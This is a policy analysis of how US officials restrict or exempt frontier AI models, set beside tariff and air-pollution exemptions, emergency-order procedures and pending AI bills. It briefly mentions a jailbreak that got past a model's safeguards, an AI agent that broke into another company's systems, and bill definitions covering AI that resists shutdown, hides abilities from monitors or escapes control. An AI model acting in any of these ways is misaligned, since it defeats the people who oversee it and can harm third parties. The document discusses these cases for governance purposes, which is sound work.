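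*Decisions on Exclusions from Section 232 Tariffs Were Not Transparent* (2021), a fuller audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, examined 115 requests to which American producers had objected. In 67 of them, the International Trade Administration had not recorded why it thought domestic supply was sufficient. In 41, it recommended denial although the objecting company had given no information about its plant's capacity. One importer said it paid more than $40 million in tariffs on tinplate after the Bureau of Industry and Security refused its requests, while it was still testing an American supplier's product.

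This looks more like regulatory capture than partisan favoritism. Officials often took steelmakers' word over that of their customers, regardless of which party each side supported. A study of donations would miss that kind of influence. BIS's record matters for AI because a large lab could object to a smaller rival's exemption in much the same way.

### Air-pollution exemptions by email

In March 2025 the EPA invited companies to email requests for relief from limits on toxic air pollution. Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act lets the president exempt a facility for up to two years if the technology to meet the standard is not available and the exemption serves national security. EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* repeated both conditions. The president can renew the exemption. No president had used the power in the 55 years since Congress created it,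 according to *A Free Pass to Polluters*, from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that opposes the exemptions.

ProPublica obtained about 3,000 pages of the emails through records requests. By May 2026, Trump had exempted more than 180 facilities, including 71 coal plants, and few companies appeared to have been refused. ProPublica later reported that the total had reached about 200 by mid-July, in 39 states and Puerto Rico. Trump exempted more petrochemical plants on about July 16 (Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026)).

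The companies' reasons varied in quality. A Pennsylvania power plant that uses much of its electricity to mine bitcoin cited national security, and Trump approved its request 11 days later. Formosa Plastics said it needed more time to install equipment and that its plastic goes into blood bags. The EPA's scientists had no meaningful role in the decisions. The White House says Biden-era rules required technology that does not exist and would have shut down critical industries, but several utilities had said publicly that they were already installing the controls.

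The proclamations were also careless. One placed a Louisiana plant in Alabama and exempted another plant that may not exist, so it is doubtful that anyone examined those cases individually.

Researchers cannot easily test whether Trump favored his donors, because too few companies are known to have been refused to compare with those that won exemptions. The stronger charge is that industry captured the regulator. A political appointee who was one of the main people behind the inbox had previously worked for a utility and a trade group for petrochemical makers. Records released to the Environmental Defense Fund show that the owner of Montana's Colstrip coal plant met another EPA appointee several times before Trump exempted the plant. The meetings do not prove that lobbying decided the case, since plants without such meetings also got exemptions.

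#### The lawsuits

Opponents have sued five times to stop the exemptions. Twelve groups challenged the coal exemptions in the federal district court in Washington (EDF's *12 Groups File Lawsuit Challenging Unlawful Exemptions*). Ten groups challenged the exemptions for 50 chemical plants and refineries, arguing that Trump's decision "grossly exceeds" his authority, according to E&E News' *Greens challenge EPA air pollution passes*. The court combined four of the cases, and the government has asked it to dismiss them, arguing that the groups lack standing and that the law leaves the decision to the president. Those cases were still pending in May 2026, more than a year after the first exemptions.

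Other suits sought basic facts. The Environmental Defense Fund asked for the EPA's records in March 2025 and sued in April after the agency missed its legal deadline (EDF's *Trump EPA Political Appointees Scrambled to Offer Free Pass to Pollute*). Another group sued because the EPA said it would not name the companies that had applied until the White House had decided (Bloomberg Law).

In February 2026 the administration repealed the stricter rule for coal plants, so their two-year exemptions became effectively permanent before any court had ruled on them.

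### The AI record so far

AI decisions share some features with both cases. BIS used a national security power to restrict Anthropic's models, and Lutnick exempted a list of partners without publishing criteria. But there are too few decisions for a statistical test, and the public record lacks the documents that could serve as evidence of favoritism instead.

The largest gap in the evidence is the unpublished partner lists. The public does not know which organizations asked for early access to GPT-5.6 or Mythos 5 and did not get it. The Center for American Progress has described two hypothetical cases. In one, the White House gives one political party early access and refuses the other. In the second, it secretly demands changes to a model's content as a condition of release.

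The government treated competing labs differently, but not always to the disadvantage of its critic, Anthropic. In June 2026 Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI only a request, yet Commerce lifted the restrictions on Anthropic's models eight days before officials cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for everyone. That timing is hard to explain if the White House mainly wanted to help OpenAI. The evidence of unequal treatment is stronger at the Pentagon, where OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government moved against Anthropic, though the two companies may have accepted different terms.

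Private lobbying preceded several decisions. Amazon and at least five other companies contacted officials before the June 12 restriction, and Sacks's call to Trump stopped the signing of an executive order in May. The Cato Institute objects that another private company raised the complaint about Fable 5 and that Anthropic then had to negotiate in private to get the controls lifted. Cato opposes a formal licensing agency but argues that even that would have to publish reasons and hear appeals. Amazon is a weak example of a rival using the government against a competitor because it owns a large stake in Anthropic. Officials also need to hear about security flaws quickly, and companies are often the first to find them.

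The NAACP, a civil rights group, sued the AI company SpaceXAI over emissions from its smokestacks, and the administration tried to have the suit dismissed. In October 2026 a judge ruled that it could not simply have the suit dismissed (Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026)). The intervention looks like favoritism, but the administration has exempted about 200 other polluters, so it may have acted out of general hostility to the rules.

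The Treasury's tariff on some chips bound for China raises a different concern, because the money goes to the government, not to a friend of the president.

None of this rules out favoritism, but the AI evidence so far consists mostly of opportunities for it and suspicions of it. The exception is the Pentagon case, in which one court found retaliation and another did not.

### Reasons for unequal treatment

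Officials sometimes treat two companies differently because their products carry different risks. Fable 5 was already available to the public when Amazon reported a jailbreak, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched GPT-5.6, so a request for a limited preview could achieve what the letter did in Anthropic's case. A fixed rule would also have missed relevant differences, such as whether a lab can trace its users. The inspector general's steel audit shows how giving officials too little discretion can cause problems. ITA barred its staff from contacting companies, even to clarify a form. An expert noted that ITA might have approved one request for steel slab if the company had explained how it planned to use the slab.

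Moving decisions elsewhere does not remove influence either. Fotak and colleagues list members of Congress from both parties who pressed USTR to help particular companies with the China tariffs. Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, intervened for several companies, and Senator Patty Murray, a Washington Democrat, sought an exclusion for empty coffee pods. Congress used to grant tariff relief itself through bills for specific products, and economists criticized that process as opaque and open to lobbying. But the bills needed support from both parties, which made it harder to punish the other side's donors. A vote in Congress on AI exemptions might therefore reduce partisan favoritism but increase favors for companies in powerful members' states.

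Courts favor parties who can pay lawyers and prove an injury. In the air-pollution cases, the government is using standing rules to keep community groups out.

### Safeguards

Some evidence supports publishing criteria for exemptions. In the steel program, the official criteria explained approvals and donations did not. But USTR also published criteria for the China tariffs, and the Clean Air Act sets its two conditions by statute. Criteria constrain officials only when someone else can check how officials apply them. A test result, such as how often a model resists a set of jailbreaks, is easier to check than a claim of "severe economic harm" or "national security".

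Outside audits are the check on favoritism with the best comparative evidence, although that evidence comes from only two tariff programs. Exemptions were linked to political donations in the China program, which had little oversight, but not in the steel program, which had an inspector general. The audits also found problems that people outside the agency could not have seen. But the inspector general did not publish the full audit until January 2021, almost three years after the steel program began, so an AI law would need much faster reviews.

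Written reasons help auditors and judges more than they deter officials directly. In the steel audit, auditors could identify weak decisions partly because the files lacked reasons. BIS published decision memoranda, but it built them from standard templates, and in five cases the text was wrong for the decision. When auditors pointed out errors, BIS replaced some memoranda without telling the public. Reasons are useful only if they address the particular case and officials keep the original version when they change it.

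Public logs make favoritism detectable but do not prevent it. Fotak and colleagues could run their test because USTR and the government's rulemaking website had posted the applications and decisions online. Officials favored Republican donors even though these records were public. Investors seemed to expect this, since share prices rose much less when a well-connected company won an exclusion. For the air-pollution exemptions, outsiders had to use records requests and lawsuits to see the applications. An AI log should include refusals as well as approvals, because otherwise nobody can tell whom officials treated worse.

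General exemptions reduce the number of favors officials can grant. In 2020 Commerce created general exclusions for some steel and aluminum products, so some importers no longer had to apply individually (GAO, *Steel and Aluminum Tariffs*, 2021). A published test open to every AI lab would have the same effect. But political influence still affected which products won exclusions from the China tariffs, even though each exclusion covered all imports of the product.

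Recusal, which keeps officials with a personal interest out of a decision, has the least direct evidence. The success of companies with connected lobbyists, and the former industry employee behind the EPA's inbox, suggest that it addresses a real problem, but none of these studies measured whether recusal rules reduce it. Banning all contact with companies could leave officials as poorly informed as ITA's staff. The inspector general instead proposed recording every discussion and sending all emails about a request to an official address. These steps would let officials ask a lab about its safeguards while leaving a record for its rivals and Congress to examine.

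## Speed, and emergency orders that must be justified afterwards

Published criteria, hearings and audits make favoritism harder, but they all take time. Officials who learn that attackers can misuse a widely available model may have only hours to act. Several older American laws let officials act at once but require them to justify the action to someone else within days.

### The case for acting within hours

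Testing before release can't find every danger. Anthropic said testers inside and outside the company spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Amazon's researchers found a way around them within two days. Once a model is public, far more people try far more things with it, so officials need some power to act after release.

The evidence may also be secret. Officials might know from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service is using a model, and might lose the source by saying so. Publishing a working jailbreak would give it to attackers before the developer could block it. But officials can claim more secrecy than they need. In a case over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government had filed its entire record on the public docket.

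The strongest reason for speed is that nobody can recall published weights. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off access quickly, as Anthropic did less than five hours after Commerce's letter arrived. If a developer publishes the weights, thousands of people may hold copies by the next day. Yet federal power is weakest over published weights, because the export regulations generally exclude published software and the White House's August framework leaves out open models.

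The June 12 restriction was less sudden than it looked. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and that officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Commerce's letter followed about a day later. The article also cites a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, officials had time to plan how to use those controls and what evidence to show the company.

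### How long each check takes

The table compares the time officials gave Anthropic with the time other checks take. The last column shows when each period would have ended if it had begun on June 12.

| Period | Length | End date if it began on June 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' deadline for Anthropic to withdraw its models | 90 minutes | The same afternoon |
| Anthropic's California complaint to a preliminary injunction | 17 days | June 29 |
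| Commerce's restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | June 30 |
| Notice to Congress of most arms sales | 30 days | July 12 |
| Time to introduce a resolution under the Congressional Review Act | 60 days, excluding long recesses | August 11 at the earliest |
| Anthropic's California complaint to final judgment | 171 days | November 30 |
| Anthropic's D.C. Circuit petition to the ruling | 200 days | December 29 |

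The arms-sale law and the Congressional Review Act would not have applied to the June 12 letter, but they show how fast Congress normally works. Only the preliminary injunction would have come before Commerce lifted the restriction, and by just one day.

That comparison makes the courts look faster than they are, because it leaves out the time a company needs to prepare a lawsuit. Anthropic sued 10 days after Defense Secretary Hegseth announced its designation, and Legion LegalTech sued 11 days after the June letter. With 10 days of preparation, an injunction at the California pace would have come on July 9. The D.C. Circuit was slower, taking 28 days to deny an emergency motion that Anthropic filed on March 11.

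### When officials may skip the hearing

The Constitution already allows the government to act before giving notice and a chance to respond in a real emergency. In her August ruling, Judge Rita Lin gave the example of freezing a suspected terrorist group's money, which the group would move if warned. Without a specific reason of that kind, the government must notify an organization before labeling it a security risk, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing.

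A developer has little to gain from hiding a model on its servers, unlike someone with money in a bank account. A public warning might prompt attackers to use a jailbreak while it still works, but a private warning to the developer carries little of that risk. Officials warned Anthropic privately on June 12, but Anthropic says they gave it only verbal evidence.

Officials can also claim urgency too easily. The Pentagon cited urgency for designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk without advance notice. Anthropic pointed out in the D.C. Circuit that the department was also requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. The department can sincerely hold both positions, since the military needs time to remove software from its systems and may not want contractors to add more of it. Still, if it could use Claude for six more months, it could probably have waited a week for a written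 reply. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the court said that what is urgent enough to justify "truncated statutory procedures" is a difficult question. In September its majority accepted the department's claim.

### Acting first and justifying later

Congress can let one official issue an emergency order and let someone else decide whether it continues. Under the strictest version, the order takes effect immediately but lapses after a few days unless a judge or board confirms it. Officials can therefore act without delay but must produce their evidence soon afterward.

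#### Emergency surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally requires a judge's approval before the government wiretaps a suspected spy or terrorist in the United States. In an emergency, the attorney general may start without it, but must inform a judge at that time and file a full application within seven days. The surveillance stops if the judge refuses or the seven days pass without an order. The government then generally can't use what it learned about Americans, except to prevent death or serious injury.

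That last rule gives officials a reason to be careful, because an unjustified wiretap produces little they can use. But Congress has extended the deadline, from 24 hours in 1978 to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

Judges who hear only the government's side can miss its mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications judges had approved to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. Unlike the target of a secret wiretap, an AI developer would know about the order against it and could correct such mistakes.

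#### Aviation safety

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground an airline immediately by suspending its operating certificate. Under 49 U.S.C. 44709, the airline has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that investigates accidents, whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the airline can fly while its appeal continues, and the board has 60 days to decide the appeal itself.

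The FAA cannot overrule the board, but the president has more influence over the board than he once did. Trump fired its vice chair in May 2025, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the courts might not protect the other members from being fired.

#### Nuclear safety

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can make an order effective immediately if public health or safety requires it, or if it believes a violation was deliberate. Under its longstanding procedure, a plant's owner has 20 days to answer and demand a hearing. The owner can also ask the commission's hearing judges to suspend the order in the meantime, arguing that it rests on "mere suspicion", unfounded allegations or error.

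These judges work for the commission, which can review their decisions. The order stays in force unless somebody sets it aside. In 1987 the commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty, and it did not allow the plant to restart until 1989.

#### Temporary restraining orders

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires sworn facts showing that serious harm would occur before the other side could respond. The order expires within 14 days, and the judge can extend it for up to 14 more for a good reason. The restrained party can ask the judge to cancel it on two days' notice, or less if the judge allows.

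Here the judge acts before the order takes effect, but can act within hours. Officials had about a day between Jassy's warning and the letter to Anthropic, which was probably enough time to put evidence before a judge.

#### The June 12 letter under each procedure

Suppose each procedure had applied to the restriction on Anthropic.

| Procedure | Who would review the restriction | First deadline | If nobody acted |
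|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency surveillance | A judge | Government applies by June 19 | The restriction ends |
| Aviation safety | A separate board | Anthropic objects by June 14; the board answers within five days | The restriction continues |
| Nuclear safety | The agency's own judges | Anthropic answers by July 2 | The restriction continues |
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, before it begins | Expires by June 26, or July 10 if extended | The restriction ends |

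Under the aviation and nuclear procedures, the company must request review. That may work for a large airline with experienced lawyers, but it is a weak check on retaliation when companies prefer not to sue, as Anthropic did in June. If a restriction expires unless a reviewer confirms it, the government has to seek review even when the company is afraid to complain.

An end date also limits what officials can obtain in exchange for lifting a restriction. Commerce's June controls had no end date. The German broadcaster DW reported that Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists broader commitments, including earlier government access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic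 says these partly continued earlier work, and it may have offered some of them anyway. But a company that expects a restriction to end within a week can more easily refuse such terms.

#### A seven-day order for an AI model

The surveillance model, with the developer taking part, is the best starting point for AI. Commerce could issue an order on June 12 and send its written reasons and evidence to a judge and to Anthropic the next day. Classified parts would go to the judge alone or to lawyers with security clearances. Anthropic would reply by June 17, and on June 19 the judge would confirm the order, narrow it or let it end.

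The judge would need a question that evidence can answer, such as whether the jailbreak gives attackers abilities they can't easily get elsewhere. When Anthropic later tested this, several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government could have repeated the tests within days. Anthropic also says that Commerce's own testing center examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. If the judge had found the same, the restriction would probably have ended on June 19, 11 days sooner than it did.

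Anthropic notes that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting one that scores how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible questions for a judge to ask, but a government body should decide which scores justify action, because the standard would restrict the companies drafting it.

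The law would also need to stop officials from issuing a new seven-day order on the eighth day. It could bar a second order against the same model unless officials have new evidence. Compensating a wrongly restricted lab is harder. Someone who obtains a temporary restraining order must normally put up money in case the order proves wrong, but Rule 65 exempts the federal government. Unless Congress decided otherwise, the lab would regain use of its model but would not recover its lost sales.

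### A review that ends in release

Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, proposes a fixed end date for pre-release reviews, which Executive Order 14409 allows to last "up to" 30 days. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) says the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 showed that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies extending it or what happens when it ends.

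De Mooy accepts that reviewing frontier models is reasonable and proposes a maximum period for each review, after which the developer could release the model. To keep restricting it, officials would have to name the law that lets them do so and state their reasons. Each review would end in one of five outcomes: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get a written explanation with only narrow security redactions, and could appeal to a different part of the government.

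Allowing release by default protects companies that officials dislike. If a model had to wait for approval, officials could hold back a critic's model by never finishing the review, and no document would show why. Under De Mooy's proposal, they would have to make and sign a decision to block the release. The default also gives the government a reason to hire enough testers.

A review deadline is difficult to apply when a model's danger is still uncertain on the last day. Suppose Lab A submits a model on March 1, 2027, for a 30-day review ending March 31. On March 28, testers find that the model broke into a simulated power-grid control system in 2 of 40 attempts. They need two more weeks to find out whether its safeguards would stop a skilled attacker.

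De Mooy's fixed delay for more evidence seems to suit this case, but its value depends on what officials must show to get it. They will fail if they have to prove that the model is dangerous, because the extra testing is meant to find that out, but if a vague concern is enough, they can delay any model. Officials should instead have to describe a specific test result, say what the remaining tests will settle, and get approval from someone outside the reviewing agency for a single 14-day extension. The review period should also pause while the developer withholds information, since otherwise a lab could get its model released by answering slowly.

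The government would also need a law to cite. Without a licensing statute, officials might stretch the export rules again on March 31, as they did in June. De Mooy's proposal therefore works best as part of a statute that creates a limited power to delay a release.

If emergency orders expire automatically, a reviewer needs a way to extend them when the danger is real. After two crashes killed 346 people, the FAA grounded Boeing's 737 MAX by emergency order in March 2019 and kept the planes on the ground for 20 months while Boeing corrected the flight-control software. If the order had expired after 30 days regardless of the evidence, airlines could have flown the planes with the fault still in them.

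### Wrong restrictions and wrong releases

Unlike a mistaken restriction, which can be lifted, a mistaken release may be permanent, depending on how the developer releases the model. If the model stays on Lab A's servers, the lab can withdraw it, monitor its users and add safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. After a withdrawal, attackers would keep any code or information they had already obtained but could get no more. If Lab A publishes the weights, people can also strip out the safeguards, and the lab can't repair the copies.

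Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 14-day delay costs Lab A and its customers $20 million a day, $280 million in total. The model has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion in damage once its weights are public, and tests run during the delay have an 80 percent chance of revealing the danger. The delay then prevents an expected $400 million in damage (1 percent × 80 percent × $50 billion), so it is worth the cost. If the lab instead keeps the model on its servers and can shut it off before the damage exceeds $5 billion, the delay prevents at most $40 million in expected damage. That is less than it costs, so the government should let the release go ahead and watch it closely.

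Nobody knows the real probabilities, and small changes in them could reverse either answer. Restrictions also do harm that is hard to undo. Hospitals and utilities may leave security holes open while they lack the model that would find them, and a lab may permanently lose customers to a rival. De Mooy points out that universities, health systems and banks discovered in June that a government decision could switch off a product they relied on. A restriction should also have an end date, because otherwise it will stay in place unless somebody has a reason to lift it.

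### Choosing the default

If a model stays on its developer's servers, officials could restrict it at once, but the restriction should lapse after seven days unless a judge confirms it.

An order against publishing weights should also take effect at once, but its first period could be longer, perhaps 30 days, because published weights can't be recalled. A judge could extend the order on specific evidence. It should end if officials stop justifying it, since otherwise an agency could ban a critic's open model by doing nothing.

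Exemptions should also have to be justified afterwards, because an unjustified favor can look as urgent as an unjustified restriction. When Commerce let listed organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, it helped people defending critical infrastructure, and it could have withdrawn their access later. Such an exemption could start immediately and lapse after 30 days unless officials published the criteria they had applied and a board or inspector general confirmed that the listed organizations met them.

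Permission to send weights or advanced chips abroad, however, should not take effect until someone outside the deciding agency has approved it, because the government can't reliably get weights or chips back. An ally that urgently needs the technology could use a model on American servers while it waits.

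## What the pending AI bills would require

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would replace the improvised procedures of June 2026 with written ones. Most would let officials restrict a dangerous model, and one would let companies escape federal rules. They differ most in who decides, what reasons that official must give, and what happens if the official does nothing.

### The FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act

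In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the U.S. House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* as a discussion draft, which sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. Its first title covers the governance of frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports that the two sponsors then turned one part of the draft into a separate bill, the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925.

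The FRONTIER Act does not require approval before a developer releases a model. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on it by the day of release, and must tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor each year.
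- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a verification organization licensed by Commerce, which judges at least every six months whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

Section 8 lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have helped with a weapon, acted without human oversight or evaded control. The bill applies "imminent" to the risk and not to the catastrophe, so a model that could cause a disaster years from now might qualify today.

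The secretary can begin with a provisional order, which takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Before issuing the order, the secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there is no time. The order lasts at most 45 days. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order that sets out the facts and the main reasons. That order lapses after 90 days, but the secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

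Each order must state what would end it and describe any correction that would remove the danger. The June 12 letter to Anthropic did neither. The developer can demand a hearing, at which the secretary has to show adequate evidence. It can also apply to have the order withdrawn, and the secretary must grant or deny the application within 14 days.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. House in July 2026. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. They would have to keep the ability to shut the system down, stop it from running or cut off particular users. After a "covered incident", the homeland security secretary could order a company to take any of these steps.

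The incident must already have happened. The definition covers cases where a system resists a lawful shutdown, hides its abilities from monitors, escapes control, or unintentionally causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. The jailbreak that Amazon reported in June would probably not qualify, because the model was following its user's instructions. An agent that breaks into another company's systems, as one of OpenAI's did this year, probably would qualify, unless it did so during structured testing, which the bill excludes.

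The secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident, but it has no end date, and the secretary does not have to give the company reasons. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order, but in the meantime it faces fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

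The secretary would also have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year by rule. The secretary could use these updates to exempt companies or systems, though Congress could review such a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The bill does not limit the export laws, so Commerce could still send letters like the one to Anthropic.

### The SANDBOX Act

The *SANDBOX Act* (2025), S. 2750, sponsored by Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, would let companies apply for waivers of federal rules so they can test or sell AI products. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* points to Utah, which has run a similar program for all industries since 2021, and to more than 50 countries that have tried the approach with financial services.

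A company would apply for a waiver to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which would forward the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency would weigh benefits such as new jobs against a list of risks that covers health and safety, physical damage to consumers' property, and deceptive business practices, but not national security. If the agency refused, it would have to explain why it could not approve even part of the request, and the company could appeal to the White House office, which could overrule the agency. A waiver would last two years, and the company could renew it four times, for a total of ten years.

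Lawfare notes that the SANDBOX Act's program cannot waive statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' right to sue. The bill uses the Congressional Review Act's definition of a rule, which excludes decisions about named companies, so a lab probably could not use the program to escape an individual letter or emergency order. But the program does cover rules that a statute requires an agency to write. If Congress passed both the SANDBOX Act and the FRONTIER Act, the White House could waive Commerce's minimum safety-framework requirements for one lab at a time.

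### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the broadest bill in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, can easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying it.

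The bill would also pause work on the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The department would oversee the removal of dangerous abilities, such as defeating shutdown commands, so it could order corrections as well as refuse a release. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

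Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would ban existing products. The bill would outlaw any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits, the first of which is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, which strongly supports Reason's reading.

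Casar has since suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI. He said on a podcast in November that it might win some Republican votes.

### Other proposals in the Senate

In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care that would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof that they had done so (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Who decides that a model is unsafe, and who reviews that decision, will matter as much as the duty of care.

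Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, have proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would also have the government review models before release.

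### The clauses that matter most

The table compares three of the bills on the same questions.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SANDBOX Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary | The agency that enforces the rule, or a White House office on appeal |
| Power | Suspend or restrict a model | Order corrections or a shutdown | Waive a rule |
| Standard | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident has occurred | Benefits outweigh listed risks |
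| Written reasons | Preliminary basis, then full findings for a final order | None owed to the company | Required for approvals and refusals |
| Length | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No end date | Two years, renewable up to ten in total |
| Who is told | Committees within 3 days; the public, for final orders | Congress, with no deadline | Congress yearly, with recipients named |
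| Who can reverse it | The secretary; a district court after a final order | The secretary; the D.C. Circuit | The White House office, for refusals; courts |
| If officials do nothing | The order lapses | The order continues | The waiver can go ahead |

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act is the most important clause in these bills. It would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other restriction on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to stop it. Commerce could no longer rely on ECRA to impose such a restriction or to shield it from most court review.

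Officials could try to avoid the clause by giving a different reason for a restriction, as Lutnick's June letter did when it cited foreign military intelligence. Under the bill, Anthropic would have to show that the real ground, "in whole or in substantial part", was the danger of the models. Officials' public statements about the jailbreak would help Anthropic prove this, but a more careful administration would not make such statements. Congress could close this gap by covering any national security restriction on a named model.

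The bill's rules on court review have a more serious gap. Until the secretary issues a final order, courts may review a provisional order only to hear a claim that the law itself or the secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A lab that says an order punished it for its speech might therefore have to wait for a final order, which is never issued if the secretary lets the provisional one lapse after 45 days. Commerce's restriction on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so under this bill it could have ended before any court could review it. A short deadline for a judge to hear challenges to provisional orders would fix this.

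The Kill Switch Act gives companies earlier access to a court, but a secretary who dislikes a company can keep its product off the market by ignoring its petition. Under the SANDBOX Act, by contrast, an understaffed agency that misses its deadline may lose the chance to object.

### A defense customer under two bills

Suppose both the FRONTIER Act and the SANDBOX Act are in force in March 2028. Lab A wants to supply its newest model to a contractor that looks for security holes in the Navy's networks, but a federal restriction prevents it.

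In the first version, Commerce has issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act that suspends the model everywhere.

1. On March 1 Lab A receives the order. Commerce must send a copy to the congressional committees by March 4.
2. On March 2 Lab A applies for a partial withdrawal. It offers to run the model on a closed network and to log every user.
3. By March 16 the secretary must answer in writing. The secretary has to lift the order to the extent that the contractor's use would not present an imminent catastrophic risk.
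4. If the secretary agrees, Commerce publishes the decision, with redactions for national security, and tells the committees within seven days.
5. If the secretary refuses, Lab A can rely on a hearing. Had it requested one on March 2, the secretary would have to decide by April 1, and the order would lapse by April 8 unless Commerce issued a final order. Lab A could then take the final order to court.

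Lab A would have a better argument if the Navy used the model itself, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Another clause lets a developer delay its public report on a deployment that is confidential for security reasons, as long as it gives Commerce a copy. Both clauses are understandable for military work, but together they make defense exemptions harder for outsiders to see.

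The bill also requires less disclosure for refusals than for approvals. If Lab B has criticized the administration and the secretary refuses it the terms Lab A received, Lab B gets written reasons, which it can compare with the published decision on Lab A. But Commerce does not have to publish the refusal or report it to Congress.

In the second version, the obstacle is an export rule. It requires a license before foreign nationals can use the model, and some of the contractor's engineers are British. Lab A asks for a waiver under the SANDBOX Act.

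1. On March 1 Lab A applies to the White House office, which must send the application to Commerce by March 15.
2. By June 13 Commerce must decide, or by July 13 if it asks for an extension. If it misses the deadline, the White House office may presume that Commerce does not object.
3. If Commerce refuses on June 13 and Lab A appeals the same day, the White House office must decide by August 12.
4. If the office overrules Commerce, it must send Lab A a written agreement by September 26. The waiver begins when the parties sign it.

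Lab A would probably have to present the contract as a test, because the program covers experiments and temporary offers to consumers. The Defense Department, which can contest an ordinary export license, would have no formal role unless it also enforced the rule.

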